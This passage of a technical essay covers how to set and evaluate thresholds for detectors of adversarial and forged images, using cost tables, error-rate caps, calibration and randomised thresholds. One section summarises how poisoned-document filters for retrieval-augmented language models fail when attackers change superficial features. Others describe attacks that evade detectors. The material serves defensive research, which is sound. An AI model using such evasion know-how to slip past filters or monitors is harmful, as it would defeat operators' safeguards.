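Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, use one score for outliers and another for ordinary errors, and accept an image only if it passes a separate threshold on each. They measure the result by F1, which combines the fraction of accepted images that the system labels correctly with the fraction of ordinary images that it both accepts and labels correctly.

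When the thresholds are chosen on the test images, two scores can't do worse than one, because the search includes every single-score rule. A fairer test sets the thresholds beforehand. Li and colleagues set theirs for a CIFAR-100 classifier using CIFAR-10 images as the outliers, then tested with handwritten digits instead.

| Scores used | F1, thresholds set beforehand | F1, best thresholds for the test |
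|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| Outlier score only | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Adding the second score raised performance by about one point over the better single score, but setting the thresholds on the wrong kind of outlier lowered it by almost six. With the best thresholds for a standard CIFAR-100 classifier, a second score raised F1 by at most 0.25 points for outliers that resembled the training images and by up to 2.1 points for very different ones. None of these outliers were adversarial examples, so the size of the benefit against attacks remains uncertain.

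Two separate thresholds also differ from the per-image rule, which adds the two risks together. Suppose an image has a 0.35 probability of being an ordinary error, 0.20 of being a forgery and 0.45 of being neither. Under the driving stakes, both risks are below their cut-offs, which are 50% for an ordinary error and 23.5% for a forgery, so separate thresholds would not flag the image. The per-image rule would, because the expected gain from flagging is 0.40 and the expected loss is 0.18.

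Cheng, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Unified Classification and Rejection*, get the probabilities from one model instead. They train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of the $K$ known classes and combine the results into $K+1$ probabilities. If $g_i$ is the score for class $i$, then

$$p_i=\frac{e^{g_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{g_j}},\qquad p_{\text{none}}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{g_j}}$$

An ordinary classifier's probabilities add up to 1 over the known classes, so it has to assign even an outlier to one of them. The extra probability $p_{\text{none}}$ removes this problem. An operator could use the probability of the chosen label as $p_c$, the total probability of the other known classes as $p_m$, and $p_{\text{none}}$ for the outliers.

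This doesn't provide a reliable $p_f$, however. Many attacks raise the score of a wrong class, and raising the score of any known class lowers $p_{\text{none}}$. A strong forgery could therefore look less like an outlier than an ordinary photograph does.

### The price of a human review

If a person looks at each flagged image and supplies the right label, a detector deserves the credit that Alkhowaiter and colleagues give it for flagging an ordinary mistake. How much credit it deserves depends on how much the review costs.

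The classical starting point is the reject rule in Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a right label costs nothing, and rejecting an image costs $c$. Accepting the image costs, on average, the probability that its label is wrong, so the best rule is to reject when that probability exceeds $c$. *ATRO* (2020), which adds a reject option to adversarial training, points out that with two classes there is no reason to reject if $c$ is one half or more, because choosing the more likely class is wrong at most half the time.

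For a detector that faces two kinds of wrong label, the consistent table from earlier gives a version of Chow's rule. In that table, a right label is worth 1, an ordinary error loses 2 and a forged label loses 20. Suppose a reviewer always supplies the right label and charges $h$. A reviewed image is then worth $1-h$, and an accepted one is worth $p_c-2p_m-20p_f$ on average. Substituting $p_c=1-p_m-p_f$ shows that review is better when

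$$3\,p_m+21\,p_f>h$$

The left side is the expected loss from a wrong label, including the lost value of the right label. At a price of 0.5, an image should go to the reviewer if its chance of an ordinary error exceeds 16.7%, if its chance of forgery exceeds 2.4%, or if smaller chances of both together bring the expected loss above 0.5.

The automatic fallback in the same table is worth −0.2 for every image, so it is always worse than review when a review costs less than 1.2 and always better when a review costs more. An operator has no reason to use both unless their relative value depends on the image.

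Replacing the fallback with review at 0.5 changes the stakes from 1.2, 1.8 and 19.8 to 0.5, 2.5 and 20.5. One ordinary error now weighs as much as 5 false alarms instead of 1.5. This reverses the choice between the two thresholds in the running example of 10,000 images:

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 430 | 1,395 |
| Total value with automatic fallback | 6,694 | 6,631 |
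| Total value with review at 0.5 | 6,995 | 7,607.5 |

The stricter threshold is better whenever a review costs less than about 1.13. This assumes that the reviewer stays accurate with more than three times as many images to check.

All these rules also depend on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated class probabilities contain errors, and proposes a different threshold for each class. Adversarial images are an extreme case, since an attack can make the classifier confident about a wrong label.

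### When a flag starts a security response

Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, treat detecting an attack as a separate goal from getting the label right. An operator who detects an attack can block the attacker's access, stop a vehicle at the side of the road or order a new medical scan. Miller et al. also point out that when the attacker supplies the picture and is the only one who receives the answer, a correct label benefits nobody else.

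A new scan may help after an ordinary mistake too, but blocking the sender punishes someone who did nothing wrong. Suppose blocking an innocent sender loses 5 and blocking an attacker gains 3. Review still loses 0.5, but getting the right label gains nothing when an attacker supplied the picture.

| | Correct | Misclassified | Forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | +1 | −2 | −20 |
| Review | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
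| Block the sender | −5 | −5 | +3 |

If the operator can only accept or block, the stake for misclassified images is −3. Flagging an ordinary error then deserves a penalty instead of credit, because blocking the sender does more harm than the wrong label. With all three actions available, the best choice is the one with the highest expected value:

| $p_c$, $p_m$, $p_f$ | Accept | Review | Block | Best action |
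|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.49 | −4.92 | Accept |
| 0.10, 0.90, 0 | −1.70 | 0.50 | −5.00 | Review |
| 0.10, 0, 0.90 | −17.90 | −0.40 | 2.20 | Block |

The last two images are equally likely to be mislabeled, but one should go to a reviewer and the other's sender should be blocked. Blocking becomes better than review when the chance of forgery exceeds about 61%. The reviewer's answer can't replace an estimate of that chance, because a corrected label shows that the classifier was wrong but not whether anyone attacked it.

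## Limits on error rates in place of a weighted sum

Many people who test detectors cap the false-alarm rate on clean images instead of assigning costs to errors. They use the threshold that just meets the cap and accept the resulting detection rate. This is the Neyman–Pearson criterion, which Provost and Fawcett define as choosing the setting with the highest detection rate among those that keep false alarms below a stated maximum. The review *Imbalanced classification* (2020) treats it as a separate approach from minimising a weighted sum of errors.

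One reason to prefer a cap on an error rate is that some harms are hard to quantify. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, gives the example of disease screening, where errors can lead to anxiety and pain. Clinicians therefore fix the accuracy they need on one class and do as well as they can on the other. A cap also suits detectors of adversarial images because nobody knows in advance which attacks will arrive, and a cap on the error rate for clean images can be set using only clean images.

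### Setting the threshold from clean images

Xu and colleagues capped the false alarm rate at 5% because a detector with many false alarms would be useless on mostly benign traffic, even if its accuracy were high. They set each threshold so that at most 5% of the legitimate images in one half of their data exceeded it, then tested on the other half. On ImageNet, the false alarm rate in the second half was 8.33%, so a detector that meets the cap on one set of images may not meet it on another. The cap also doesn't guarantee a high detection rate. With the one threshold used for CIFAR-10, the detector caught every successful example from one CW attack but only 20.8% of those from FGSM.

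*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a newer detector, for models that take both images and text, that uses a cap of 2%. A small added network breaks the model's internal signals into thousands of features, and the detector counts how many attack-related features an image activates. Choosing those features requires some attacked images, but the threshold is set using 100 clean ones.

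Yun and colleagues give a precise rule for this step. The operator collects suspicion scores for $n$ clean images, sorts them from lowest to highest, and uses the score in place $k$ as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the cap and

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. With 100 images and a cap of 5%, $101\times0.95=95.95$, so the threshold is the 96th score. A new clean image's score is equally likely to land in any of the 101 positions before, between and after the sorted scores. Five of these lie above the 96th score, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/101, or 4.95%. With fewer than 19 images, $k$ is larger than $n$ and the detector flags nothing, because no score in the sample is high enough to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. A cap of 0.1% needs at least 999 images.

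The guarantee requires the calibration scores and the future scores to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Random draws from one population satisfy this. The operator must also finish building the score before calibrating it. Yun and colleagues tested what happens when the clean images change after calibration at 5%:

| Change to the clean images | False alarms, old threshold | False alarms, recalibrated |
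|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Random noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |

A new camera or a different compression setting could push the error rate above its cap even without an attacker. Recalibrating on the new images brought the rate back under the cap in all five cases.

### An average guarantee

Even with exchangeable images, the rule holds the false-alarm rate to 5% only on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With a single set of 100 images, the true rate has a 44% chance of being above 5%. When Yun and colleagues repeated the calibration with different sets of 100, the rate on other images averaged 5.25%, but for one set in 20 it was above about 8.3%. With sets of 1,000, the 8.3% threshold fell to 6.2%.

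Huang distinguishes keeping an error rate within a limit on average from doing so with high probability. Setting the threshold at the 99th of 100 scores instead of the 96th cuts the chance that the false-alarm rate exceeds 5% from 44% to about 4%. It also lowers the average false-alarm rate to 2%, but the detector then misses more attacks. Huang also shows that fitting a linear classifier and its threshold to the same data makes the error rate exceed the limit on average, because the error rate on that data underestimates the rate on new data. This supports Yun and colleagues' use of separate images for calibration.

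The detector for picture-and-text models sets its threshold at the 98% quantile of 100 clean scores. The paper presents this as ensuring that at most 2% of clean images raise an alarm, but if the quantile is simply the 98th-lowest score, the expected rate is 3/101, or about 3%. The rule of Yun and colleagues would use the 99th-lowest score.

Under a cap on the share of all clean images flagged, flags on images the classifier mislabels count as false alarms, as they do in the two-group ROC curve. The ImageNet classifier that Xu and colleagues used labels only 68.36% of test images correctly. At that accuracy, a detector that flagged one in six of the misclassified images and nothing else would exceed a 5% cap. Pang and colleagues avoid this by capping flags only on images the classifier labels correctly, so the operator needs true labels for the calibration images.

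### The weights behind a cap

In practice, an operator who chooses a cap on an error rate has also chosen a range of weights, which the operator can work out. *Instance-Based Classification through Hypothesis Testing* (2019), however, calls weighting and capping fundamentally different approaches.

The FGSM results of Yun and colleagues, given earlier, show how. Count a clean error when the system mislabels or flags a clean image, and an attack error when it accepts a wrong label on an attacked one. Suppose attacks make up 1% of inputs, so there are 99 clean images for each attacked one. Moving from 1% to 5% false positives adds 3.24 clean errors per 100 clean images and removes 20.11 attack errors per 100 attacked ones. The move is worthwhile if an attack error counts at least

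$$\frac{99\times3.24}{20.11}\approx16$$

times as much as a clean error. Going on to 10% adds another 3.93 clean errors and removes 5.72 attack errors, which is worthwhile only above a ratio of 68. An operator who prefers 5% to both alternatives therefore acts as if one attack error were as bad as 16 to 68 clean ones.

The range moves with the share of attacks, although the cap doesn't:

| Share of inputs attacked | Clean errors per attack error, if 5% is the best of the three |
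|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 to 6.2 |
| 1% | 16 to 68 |
| 0.1% | 161 to 686 |
| 0.01% | 1,611 to 6,870 |

The driving weights of Alkhowaiter and colleagues, which count one missed forgery as 3.25 false alarms, would fit the 5% setting only if attackers altered roughly 5% to 17% of all images. Either 3.25 is too low for a car or a 5% cap allows too many false alarms, and an operator who looked only at the cap would not notice the conflict.

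The range also depends on the attack. With 1% of inputs attacked, the ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost at which a 10% false-alarm rate becomes better than 5% is 68 for FGSM, about 150 for CW, 380 for AutoAttack (a standard set of several attacks) and 960 for PGD. The detector already catches 99.27% of the PGD images at 5%, so allowing more false alarms catches very few additional ones. A cap sets the same limit on false alarms regardless of how many more attacks the detector would catch at a higher limit.

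### A setting that no weights select

Some settings can meet a pair of limits but never win on a weighted sum. Consider another invented detector, and leave misclassified images aside:

| Setting | Correct images accepted | Forged images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 5% |
| Middle | 75% | 25% |
| Loose | 98% | 50% |

If an operator wants to accept at least 70% of correct images and at most 30% of forged ones, only the middle setting qualifies. Let $r$ be the stake times the share for forged images, divided by the same product for correct ones. The middle setting beats the strict one if $0.15>0.20r$, which means $r<0.75$. It beats the loose one if $0.25r>0.23$, which means $r>0.92$. No value of $r$ meets both conditions, so a weighted sum never ranks the middle setting first.

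On a graph with forged acceptances along the bottom and correct acceptances up the side, the middle setting lies below the straight line joining the other two. Provost and Fawcett prove that a setting is best for some combination of costs and shares only if it lies on the convex hull, the outline of a string stretched over the top of all the points. The middle setting is inside the hull, so it is not best for any combination.

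An operator who wants a result between two hull settings can choose between them for each image with a weighted coin toss. If the detector uses the loose setting for 26% of images and the strict one for the rest, it accepts 70% of correct images and about 17% of forged ones. This meets both limits and accepts fewer forgeries than the middle setting. If the detector uses the loose setting for 39% of images, it accepts 75% of correct images, the same as the middle setting, and 23% of forged ones, compared with the middle setting's 25%.

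Provost and Fawcett warn that two constraints can rule out every point on the hull and leave only points inside it. A minimum acceptance rate for correct images and a maximum for forged ones can't do that, because directly above any point inside the hull is a point on it with the same acceptance rate for forged images and a higher one for correct images.

### Objections to tossing a coin

Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, note that optimising under constraints often produces randomised classifiers, which can be awkward to use. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, explain that the same person may get different treatment on different occasions, and that a classifier that is right 99% of the time on each input will probably fail within a few hundred attempts. In the example, a forgery that only the loose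 setting accepts has a 26% chance of passing each time the attacker submits it, and a 95% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

Most ways of removing the random choice between the strict and loose settings also lose the mixture of the two. For classifiers that add noise to the image, *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) draws the random numbers in advance and takes a majority vote, so that critical decisions give the same input the same label every time. With the two detector settings, most draws would pick the strict one, so a vote over many draws would reproduce it. Another option, which Wu and colleagues analyse, is to draw one random threshold and keep it for all inputs. The operator would then have either the strict or the loose setting permanently, and each breaks one of the limits.

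The method of Cotter and colleagues keeps the overall rates closer to the intended ones. It computes a fixed pseudo-random number from each input, so the same image always gets the same decision. But two almost identical images can get opposite decisions, and an attacker could change one pixel to get a new number. Wu and colleagues propose a compromise that usually puts similar inputs in the same group.

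The operator doesn't need randomness in this example. The first batch of images, between the strict and middle thresholds, contains 15% of the correct images and 20% of the forged ones. The second, between the middle and loose thresholds, contains 23% and 25%. The second batch has the better ratio of correct to forged images, although the detector scores it as more suspicious. If the operator accepts the second batch and flags the first, the detector accepts 83% of correct images and 30% of forged ones, which just meets both limits. A weighted sum would select this rule whenever $r$ is between 0.75 and 0.92. With a small test set, the difference between the batches might be chance. If it holds up on new images, the fault is in the suspicion score rather than in this odd-looking rule.

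### Choosing between a limit and a sum

A cap on false alarms is easier to set and check than a weighted sum. It needs no weights for the two kinds of error and no estimate of how common attacks are, and clean images are enough to test it. That suits a researcher comparing detectors, or a supplier who doesn't know where customers will use one. For someone running a detector in a known setting, this simplicity is a weakness, because the cap stays at 5% whether attacks make up a tenth of the traffic or a ten-thousandth, and whether a false alarm stops a car on a motorway or makes someone retake a photograph.

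A weighted sum counts both kinds of error, but it lets many small gains outweigh a rare disaster. With the consistent table from earlier, one missed forgery weighs as much as 16.5 false alarms, so a looser threshold that avoids 17 false alarms can justify letting another forgery through. Even with a weight of 10,000, enough avoided false alarms would justify another missed forgery. An operator may reasonably refuse to trade a fatal accident for any number of correctly read road signs, and can express that refusal by setting a limit on accepted forgeries.

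If a detector may miss at most 30% of adversarial examples, then missing 31% is unacceptable whatever the operator would gain in return, while a cut from 30% to 5% earns no credit unless another part of the scoring rewards it. This limit is also much harder to verify than a cap on the share of clean images wrongly flagged, because a test can measure the miss rate only on the attacks it includes.

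A limit and a weighted sum work well together when the limit reflects a real constraint, such as Provost and Fawcett's example of a workforce that can handle only a fixed number of cases. Suppose a reviewer can check 600 flags in every 10,000 images, of which 100 are attacked, and the operator counts an attack error as 100 clean errors. On the FGSM figures, the 5% setting produces about 580 flags and the 10% setting about 1,085. The 10% setting has the lower weighted sum but produces more flags than the reviewer can check, so the operator should use 5%, the best of the remaining settings. This raises the weighted sum by the equivalent of about 183 clean errors per 10,000 images, which the operator can compare with the cost of hiring a second reviewer.

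## Thresholds when attacks differ from those in the test set

Weighted scores and limits on error rates both rely on acceptance rates measured on test images. If those rates are different in practice, the threshold that looked best in testing may no longer be the best choice.

### Tuning and testing on the same images

Alkhowaiter and colleagues choose $k$ on the same images they use to report results. Some of the 100 settings will do better on these images than they would on others, and picking the lowest score favours those settings. The reported result is therefore probably a little too good, and another $k$ may be better for new images.

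Chance can change which of the invented detector's three settings scores best. With the driving stakes, on a test set of 7,738 correct, 2,252 misclassified and 10 forged images, the medium setting scores 2,333 and the loose one 2,306. Across random test sets of this size, the gap of 27 has a standard deviation of about 13, so the loose setting would score higher on roughly one set in 50. With a tenth as many images, it would score higher on about one set in four. Choosing the loose setting by mistake would hardly matter, because it is only about 1% worse.

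When neighbouring thresholds score almost the same, chance can easily lead the operator to pick the wrong one, but the mistake has little effect on the score. When the score drops steeply on both sides of the best threshold, the operator is more likely to find it, but a later change in the images can make that threshold score much worse. Testers who publish the score at every threshold let readers see which case applies.

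Chance affects the ranking of settings much more when a rare event has a high stake. Suppose a missed forgery has a stake of 600 instead of 1.3. On the same realistic mix, the strict setting scores 1,377 on average and the medium one 1,135. The strict setting scores higher because it stops an average of 1.5 more of the 10 forgeries. But in a single test set with 10 forgeries, there is a 54% chance that it stops at most one more, and the test then wrongly ranks the medium setting higher. If the operator instead measures the acceptance rate on 1,000 forged images and scales it to the expected share, the chance of a wrong ranking drops below one in 1,000.

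The usual way to avoid tuning on test data is to choose the threshold on one set of images and report results on another. Cross-validation makes better use of a small set. The threshold tuner in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, by default splits the tuning data into five parts, trains on four and scores every candidate threshold on the fifth. It repeats this for each part and keeps the threshold with the best average score. The tool is for two classes, but an operator can treat all wrong labels as one class and weight each image by its stake. Each photograph and its attacked copies should stay in the same part, or the tuning and scoring images will be nearly identical. The final result should still come from images not used in the tuning.

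### Attacks that the tuning left out

Testing a threshold on new images made with the same attack can show whether it did well by chance, but not whether it suits only that attack. In the published scheme, the best $k$ for filtering inappropriate content is 14 under FGSM and 1 under the other three attacks.

Based on the earlier counts, an operator who tunes on FGSM and then meets DeepFool loses at least about 159 points compared with using $k=1$. At $k=14$ the detector accepts about 827 more ordinary errors than at $k=1$, which lowers the score by 165 points at a stake of 0.2. The looser setting can recover at most 6 points, by keeping the six correct images that DeepFool leaves. Any additional forgeries it accepts would increase the loss, but the paper doesn't report how many there are.

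However, much of this difference comes from the unusual shares in the DeepFool test. If 10 images in 10,000 are forged and the content weights apply, forgeries can change the score by at most 3 points, and the best $k$ is nearly the same for every attack. The type of attack matters much more at a stake of 600.

A new attack can also make the suspicion score itself useless if the detector learned from attacked images. Yun and colleagues compared several detectors on ImageNet images attacked with PGD. The LID detector had an AUC of 98.09% when its training included PGD and 52.56%, barely better than guessing, when it didn't. The AUC of the LNG detector dropped only from 98.42% to 89.61%.

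Testers can reveal this weakness by tuning the detector on one kind of bad input and scoring it on another. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) proposed such a protocol for outliers, OD-test, in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. The tester fits the detector's threshold and other settings on ordinary images and one set of outliers, then measures accuracy on new ordinary images and a different set of outliers. For a classifier of animals and vehicles, the first outliers might be handwritten digits and the second pictures of clothing. The tester repeats this for every combination and averages the results.

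Across 308 combinations, the protocol gave much lower accuracy than the usual test with one set of outliers. A network trained to separate ordinary images from outliers was almost perfect on the kind used in training, but averaged 68% on the others, where guessing gives 50%. The usual test generally overstated accuracy most for the methods with the most freedom to fit the first outliers. The best method averaged less than 80% under the protocol. Shafaei and colleagues used equal numbers of ordinary images and outliers, but note that a practitioner can build the frequency and risk of outliers into the objective.

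The same protocol would work with a weighted score and adversarial attacks. Four attacks give 12 ordered pairs of a tuning attack and a test attack. With the content weights, tuning selects the right $k$ only in the six pairs that don't include FGSM. With the driving weights, it selects $k=1$ in all 12 pairs. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because flagging every input would have scored even better under the three stronger attacks.

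### A good ranking with a useless threshold

A detector's threshold can stop working even when the detector still ranks bad inputs above good ones. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found this in filters for document retrieval. Many language models answer questions using documents retrieved from a large collection, and an attacker can insert false documents into that collection. A filter checks each retrieved document and either passes it to the model or blocks it.

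Their pricing rule is the two-group version of the rule for single images. If a missed false document costs $\rho$ times as much as a wrongly blocked good one, the filter should block a document when the probability that it is false is at least

$$\frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

Illustrative cost ratios of 1, 5, 10 and 20 give thresholds of 50%, 16.7%, 9.1% and 4.8%. The rule assumes that the probabilities are accurate on the inputs the filter receives in use.

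Kumar and Sahaym tested ten filters on general, medical, financial and legal documents. For each collection, they used 40 questions to train their own filter, 20 to set thresholds and 40 for the final test. They then changed one superficial feature of the false documents, such as their length, left the false claim intact, and ran the filters again without adjusting the thresholds.

| Filter and change | AUC before and after | Missed before and after, original threshold | Missed after, at 5% false alarms |
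|---|---|---|---|
| Their own filter, medical documents, length changed | 1.000, 0.953 | 0%, 98.6% | 32.1% |
| RAGuard, general documents, copied question removed | 0.953, 0.758 | 19.1%, 76.3% | 79.6% |
| First stage of TrustRAG, medical documents, length changed | no score | 0%, 82.7% | no score |

In the first row, the ranking is still good but the threshold is in the wrong place. A new threshold would catch about two-thirds of the false documents with 5% false alarms. In the second row, the ranking is worse too, so moving the threshold helps little. An operator who saw only the AUC would have no warning of the first failure, because 0.953 looks like a good result.

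Repairing the threshold without examples of the new attack is harder. In a similar test on medical documents, a threshold based on the scores of good documents reduced misses from 98.3% to 75.0% but raised false alarms by 1.47 percentage points. In three other tests, correcting the probabilities for a changed share of false documents left the harm unchanged in two and increased it in the third. This fits Elkan's condition that only the shares may change, not the inputs within each group.

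In 26 combinations of documents and attacks, Kumar and Sahaym compared a fixed threshold of 50%, the threshold based on $\rho$, and a version adjusted for trust in the document's source. All three led to identical decisions in 12 combinations. In two of those, $\rho$ was 1, so the first two thresholds were the same. With the original medical documents, the filter rated almost everything close to 0 or 1, so no score fell between the fixed threshold and the one based on $\rho$, and the test can't show whether $\rho$ was well chosen.

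The choice of threshold made a difference where scores were less extreme. On legal documents with changed lengths, the cost-based threshold reduced total harm per 1,000 questions to 2,585, from 4,195 with the fixed threshold. Misses fell from 6.3% to 3.6%, while false alarms rose from 4.1% to 8.1%.

The tests were small, and the worst failure was in the authors' own filter. A different kind of model using the same inputs missed none of the lengthened medical documents, so a rise in the miss rate from 0% to 98.6% is probably not typical. But readers often can't check for this kind of failure, because 12 of 21 published evaluations of such defences give no false-alarm rate at the threshold in use.

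### Attackers who know about the detector

The new attacks discussed so far were not aimed at the detector. An attacker who knows how the detector works can do much more damage. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded every one with attacks that targeted that specific detector. Five gave no more protection than having no detector, three gave slightly more, and two helped only on simple images.

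Six of the ten detectors were also much weaker than people had believed against a strong attack by someone unaware of the detector. Two detectors trained on attacked images caught about 98% of such attacks on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, for which their designers had made no claims, they flagged 40% of clean images when set to catch 70% of attacks.

More recent detectors still lose much of their protection against informed attackers. Yun and colleagues report robust accuracy, which here is the percentage of images on which the attacker fails to get a wrong label past the detector. They count only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. These results are for CIFAR-10, with the same limit on how much the attacker may change each pixel:

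| Attacker | Robust accuracy at 5% false positives | At 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the classifier's outputs | 97.62% | 97.85% |
| Knows the detector, first method | 33.70% | 80.77% |
| Knows the detector, second method (strongest version) | 20.72% | 68.53% |

Against the strongest attack, raising the false-positive rate from 5% to 50% flags 45 more of every 100 clean images and stops about 48 more of every 100 attacks, though almost a third of attacks still succeed. If 1% of images are attacked, the higher rate is worthwhile only if a successful attack is at least about 93 times as bad as a false alarm.

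Which of two detectors is better can also depend on the attacker's limits. At 5% false positives against the first method, a rival detector called BEYOND scored 88.38% when the attacker could make only small changes, compared with 75.40% for the detector by Yun and colleagues. With the larger limit used in the table, BEYOND scored 13.80%, compared with 33.70% for the other detector.

Adversarially training the classifier helped much more than moving the threshold. When Yun and colleagues combined their detector with such a classifier, robust accuracy against the second method was above 93% at a 5% false positive rate.

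### The worst case at each threshold

An operator who averages a weighted score over the attacks in a test set assumes that attackers will keep using those attacks in the same proportions. A more cautious operator can find the most damaging attack for each threshold, calculate the score under that attack, and choose the threshold with the best of these scores. The operator has to repeat the attack at every threshold because an attacker would make different adversarial examples against a strict detector than against a loose one.

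A change in attacks can change which setting to choose, for example when the stake for a missed forgery is 600. Suppose attackers adapt, so that the invented detector accepts 90%, 95% and 99% of forgeries at its three settings instead of 5%, 20% and 50%. The mix is still 7,738 correct, 2,252 misclassified and 10 forged images, and the other two stakes are 0.4.

| | Flag everything | Strict | Medium | Loose | Accept everything |
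|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score against the known attack | 0 | 1,377 | 1,135 | −687 | −3,806 |
| Score against the adapted attack | 0 | −3,723 | −3,365 | −3,627 | −3,806 |

Of the detector's three settings, strict is best against the known attack and medium is best against the adapted one. Moving from medium to strict withholds about 2,300 more correct labels in both cases, but it stops an average of only 0.5 more forgeries under the adapted attack, compared with 1.5 under the known one. Weighting attacks more heavily doesn't justify a stricter threshold if that threshold fails to stop them.

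Against the adapted attack, the detector's medium setting is best when the weight on a missed forgery is below about 246. Above that, flagging every input is better than using the detector at any setting, which can justify withdrawing the classifier. The strict setting is not the best choice at any weight.

The worst case may be too pessimistic if few attackers can adapt. With a stake of 600, the strict setting remains the best choice as long as adapted attacks make up less than about 27% of forgeries. Above that share, flagging everything is better. An operator can often use this figure without knowing the exact percentage, by judging whether skilled attackers are a small minority.

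Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, studied a similar choice as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains what the defender loses. Their classifier could take costs into account when choosing a label, but they had no detector. They divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 900 ordinary and 100 sensitive ones. They assigned a cost of 200 to mistaking a sensitive class for an ordinary one, 5 to the reverse, and 1 or 2 to other mistakes.

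The defender could return either the most likely label or the one with the lowest expected cost. Calibration, which adjusts the classifier's probabilities to match how often it is right, was optional. The table shows the average cost per image under three attacks:

| Defender returns | Attack aims at random labels | Attack aims at costly labels | Attack aims to raise expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
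| Most likely label | 8.43 | 8.45 | 13.97 |
| Lowest-cost label, uncalibrated | 2.95 | 3.00 | 4.16 |
| Lowest-cost label, calibrated | 3.22 | 3.25 | 3.39 |

A defender who tested only the first two attacks would skip calibration and then incur a cost of 4.16 when the attacker switched to the third. The worst-case rule selects calibration, which limits the cost to 3.39. That combination is also a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. Considering costs lowered the classifier's accuracy on unattacked images to 57.5% with calibration and 61.2% without, from 68.3% when it chose the most likely label. Hartnett and colleagues chose the costs largely arbitrarily and warn that other costs or attacks could change the result.

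### Random thresholds

A game over thresholds often has no such stable pair of choices. If the defender always uses the same threshold, an attacker who knows it can stay just below it. The defender would then do better with a slightly stricter threshold, and the attacker would adjust again. Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014) show in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* that the defender can lower the expected cost by choosing the threshold at random. In their example, an attacker guessing passwords decides how many to try per second. More guesses raise the chance of success but are easier to detect.

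In one of their simple cases, the threshold runs from 0, which flags everything, to 1, which flags nothing. False alarms and missed attacks each cost 1. Twice as many attackers react to the detector as never react. An attacker who reacts earns $1+t$ from an undetected attack of strength $t$, loses 1 if caught, and attacks only if the expected gain is positive.

If only the first kind of attacker existed, the best threshold would be 0.5, at an expected cost of 0.5. With that threshold fixed, the others attack at strength 0.5 and add 2, for a total of 2.5. Flagging everything stops all attacks but costs 1 in false alarms. Now suppose the defender flags everything 60% of the time and uses 0.5 the other 40%. The most profitable attack earns 1.5 with probability 0.4 and loses 1 with probability 0.6, which averages zero, so those attackers stay away. The expected cost is

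$$0.6\times1+0.4\times0.5=0.8$$

The exact optimum also uses thresholds between 0 and 0.5 and has a cost of about 0.78. Lisý and colleagues prove that it requires infinitely many thresholds, but that a modest number comes close to the optimum.

This saving depends on the penalty for being caught. If being flagged has no consequences for the attacker, any chance of success makes an attack worthwhile, and the attacker can keep trying. Random thresholds therefore make more sense for an operator who blocks suspicious senders than for one who only withholds the label.

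Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, extend the idea to a defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants. The defender assigns probabilities to several types of attacker and may use any rule for flagging inputs. The model includes most of the quantities used in the weighted score: a gain for each detected attack, a loss for each missed one, a penalty for each false alarm and a fixed share of attacks. All its equilibria require random choices. The defender's equilibrium strategy also gives the best worst-case result, averaged over the types of attacker, so it is a randomized version of the worst-case rule.

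A related method, from *Randomized Prediction Games* (2016), improved the trade-off between detection and false alarms on handwritten digits, spam and malware, even against attacks its designers had not anticipated.

Choosing a threshold at random can help only if some of the available thresholds stop the attack. In the adapted-forgery example, the invented detector accepts at least 90% of the forgeries at every setting. Choosing randomly among the three settings would give an average score between −3,723 and −3,365, so the operator could do no better than always using the medium setting or flagging everything.

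## Comparing detectors by expected cost

An operator choosing a threshold for one detector needs only the differences between scores, so anything that stays the same at every threshold drops out. Ranking several detectors takes more care. Their suspicion scores have different scales, so each detector needs its own threshold, suited to the operator's stakes and shares. The operator can then compare expected costs:

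$$E=s_c\,\pi_c\,(1-a_c)+s_m\,\pi_m\,a_m+s_f\,\pi_f\,a_f$$

Expected cost is the average loss per image relative to a perfect detector. In the running example of 10,000 images, with the stakes of 1.2, 1.8 and 19.8 from the consistent table, the looser threshold has a total loss of 2,106, or 0.21 per image.

The ranking is fair only if all the detectors are paired with the same classifier, because otherwise the three groups contain different images. For example, a perfect detector paired with a classifier that is always wrong has an expected cost of 0 but never returns a label. An operator comparing classifier-detector pairs should use the total value of each pair, including the labels it returns. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning about AUC in *ECUASn*, arguing that if two systems give different answers, comparing the AUCs of their confidence scores is like comparing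 results from two different datasets.

### A higher AUC at a higher cost

The AUC is the unweighted average of the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. Most of that range is irrelevant to an operator who would never flag half of all correct images.

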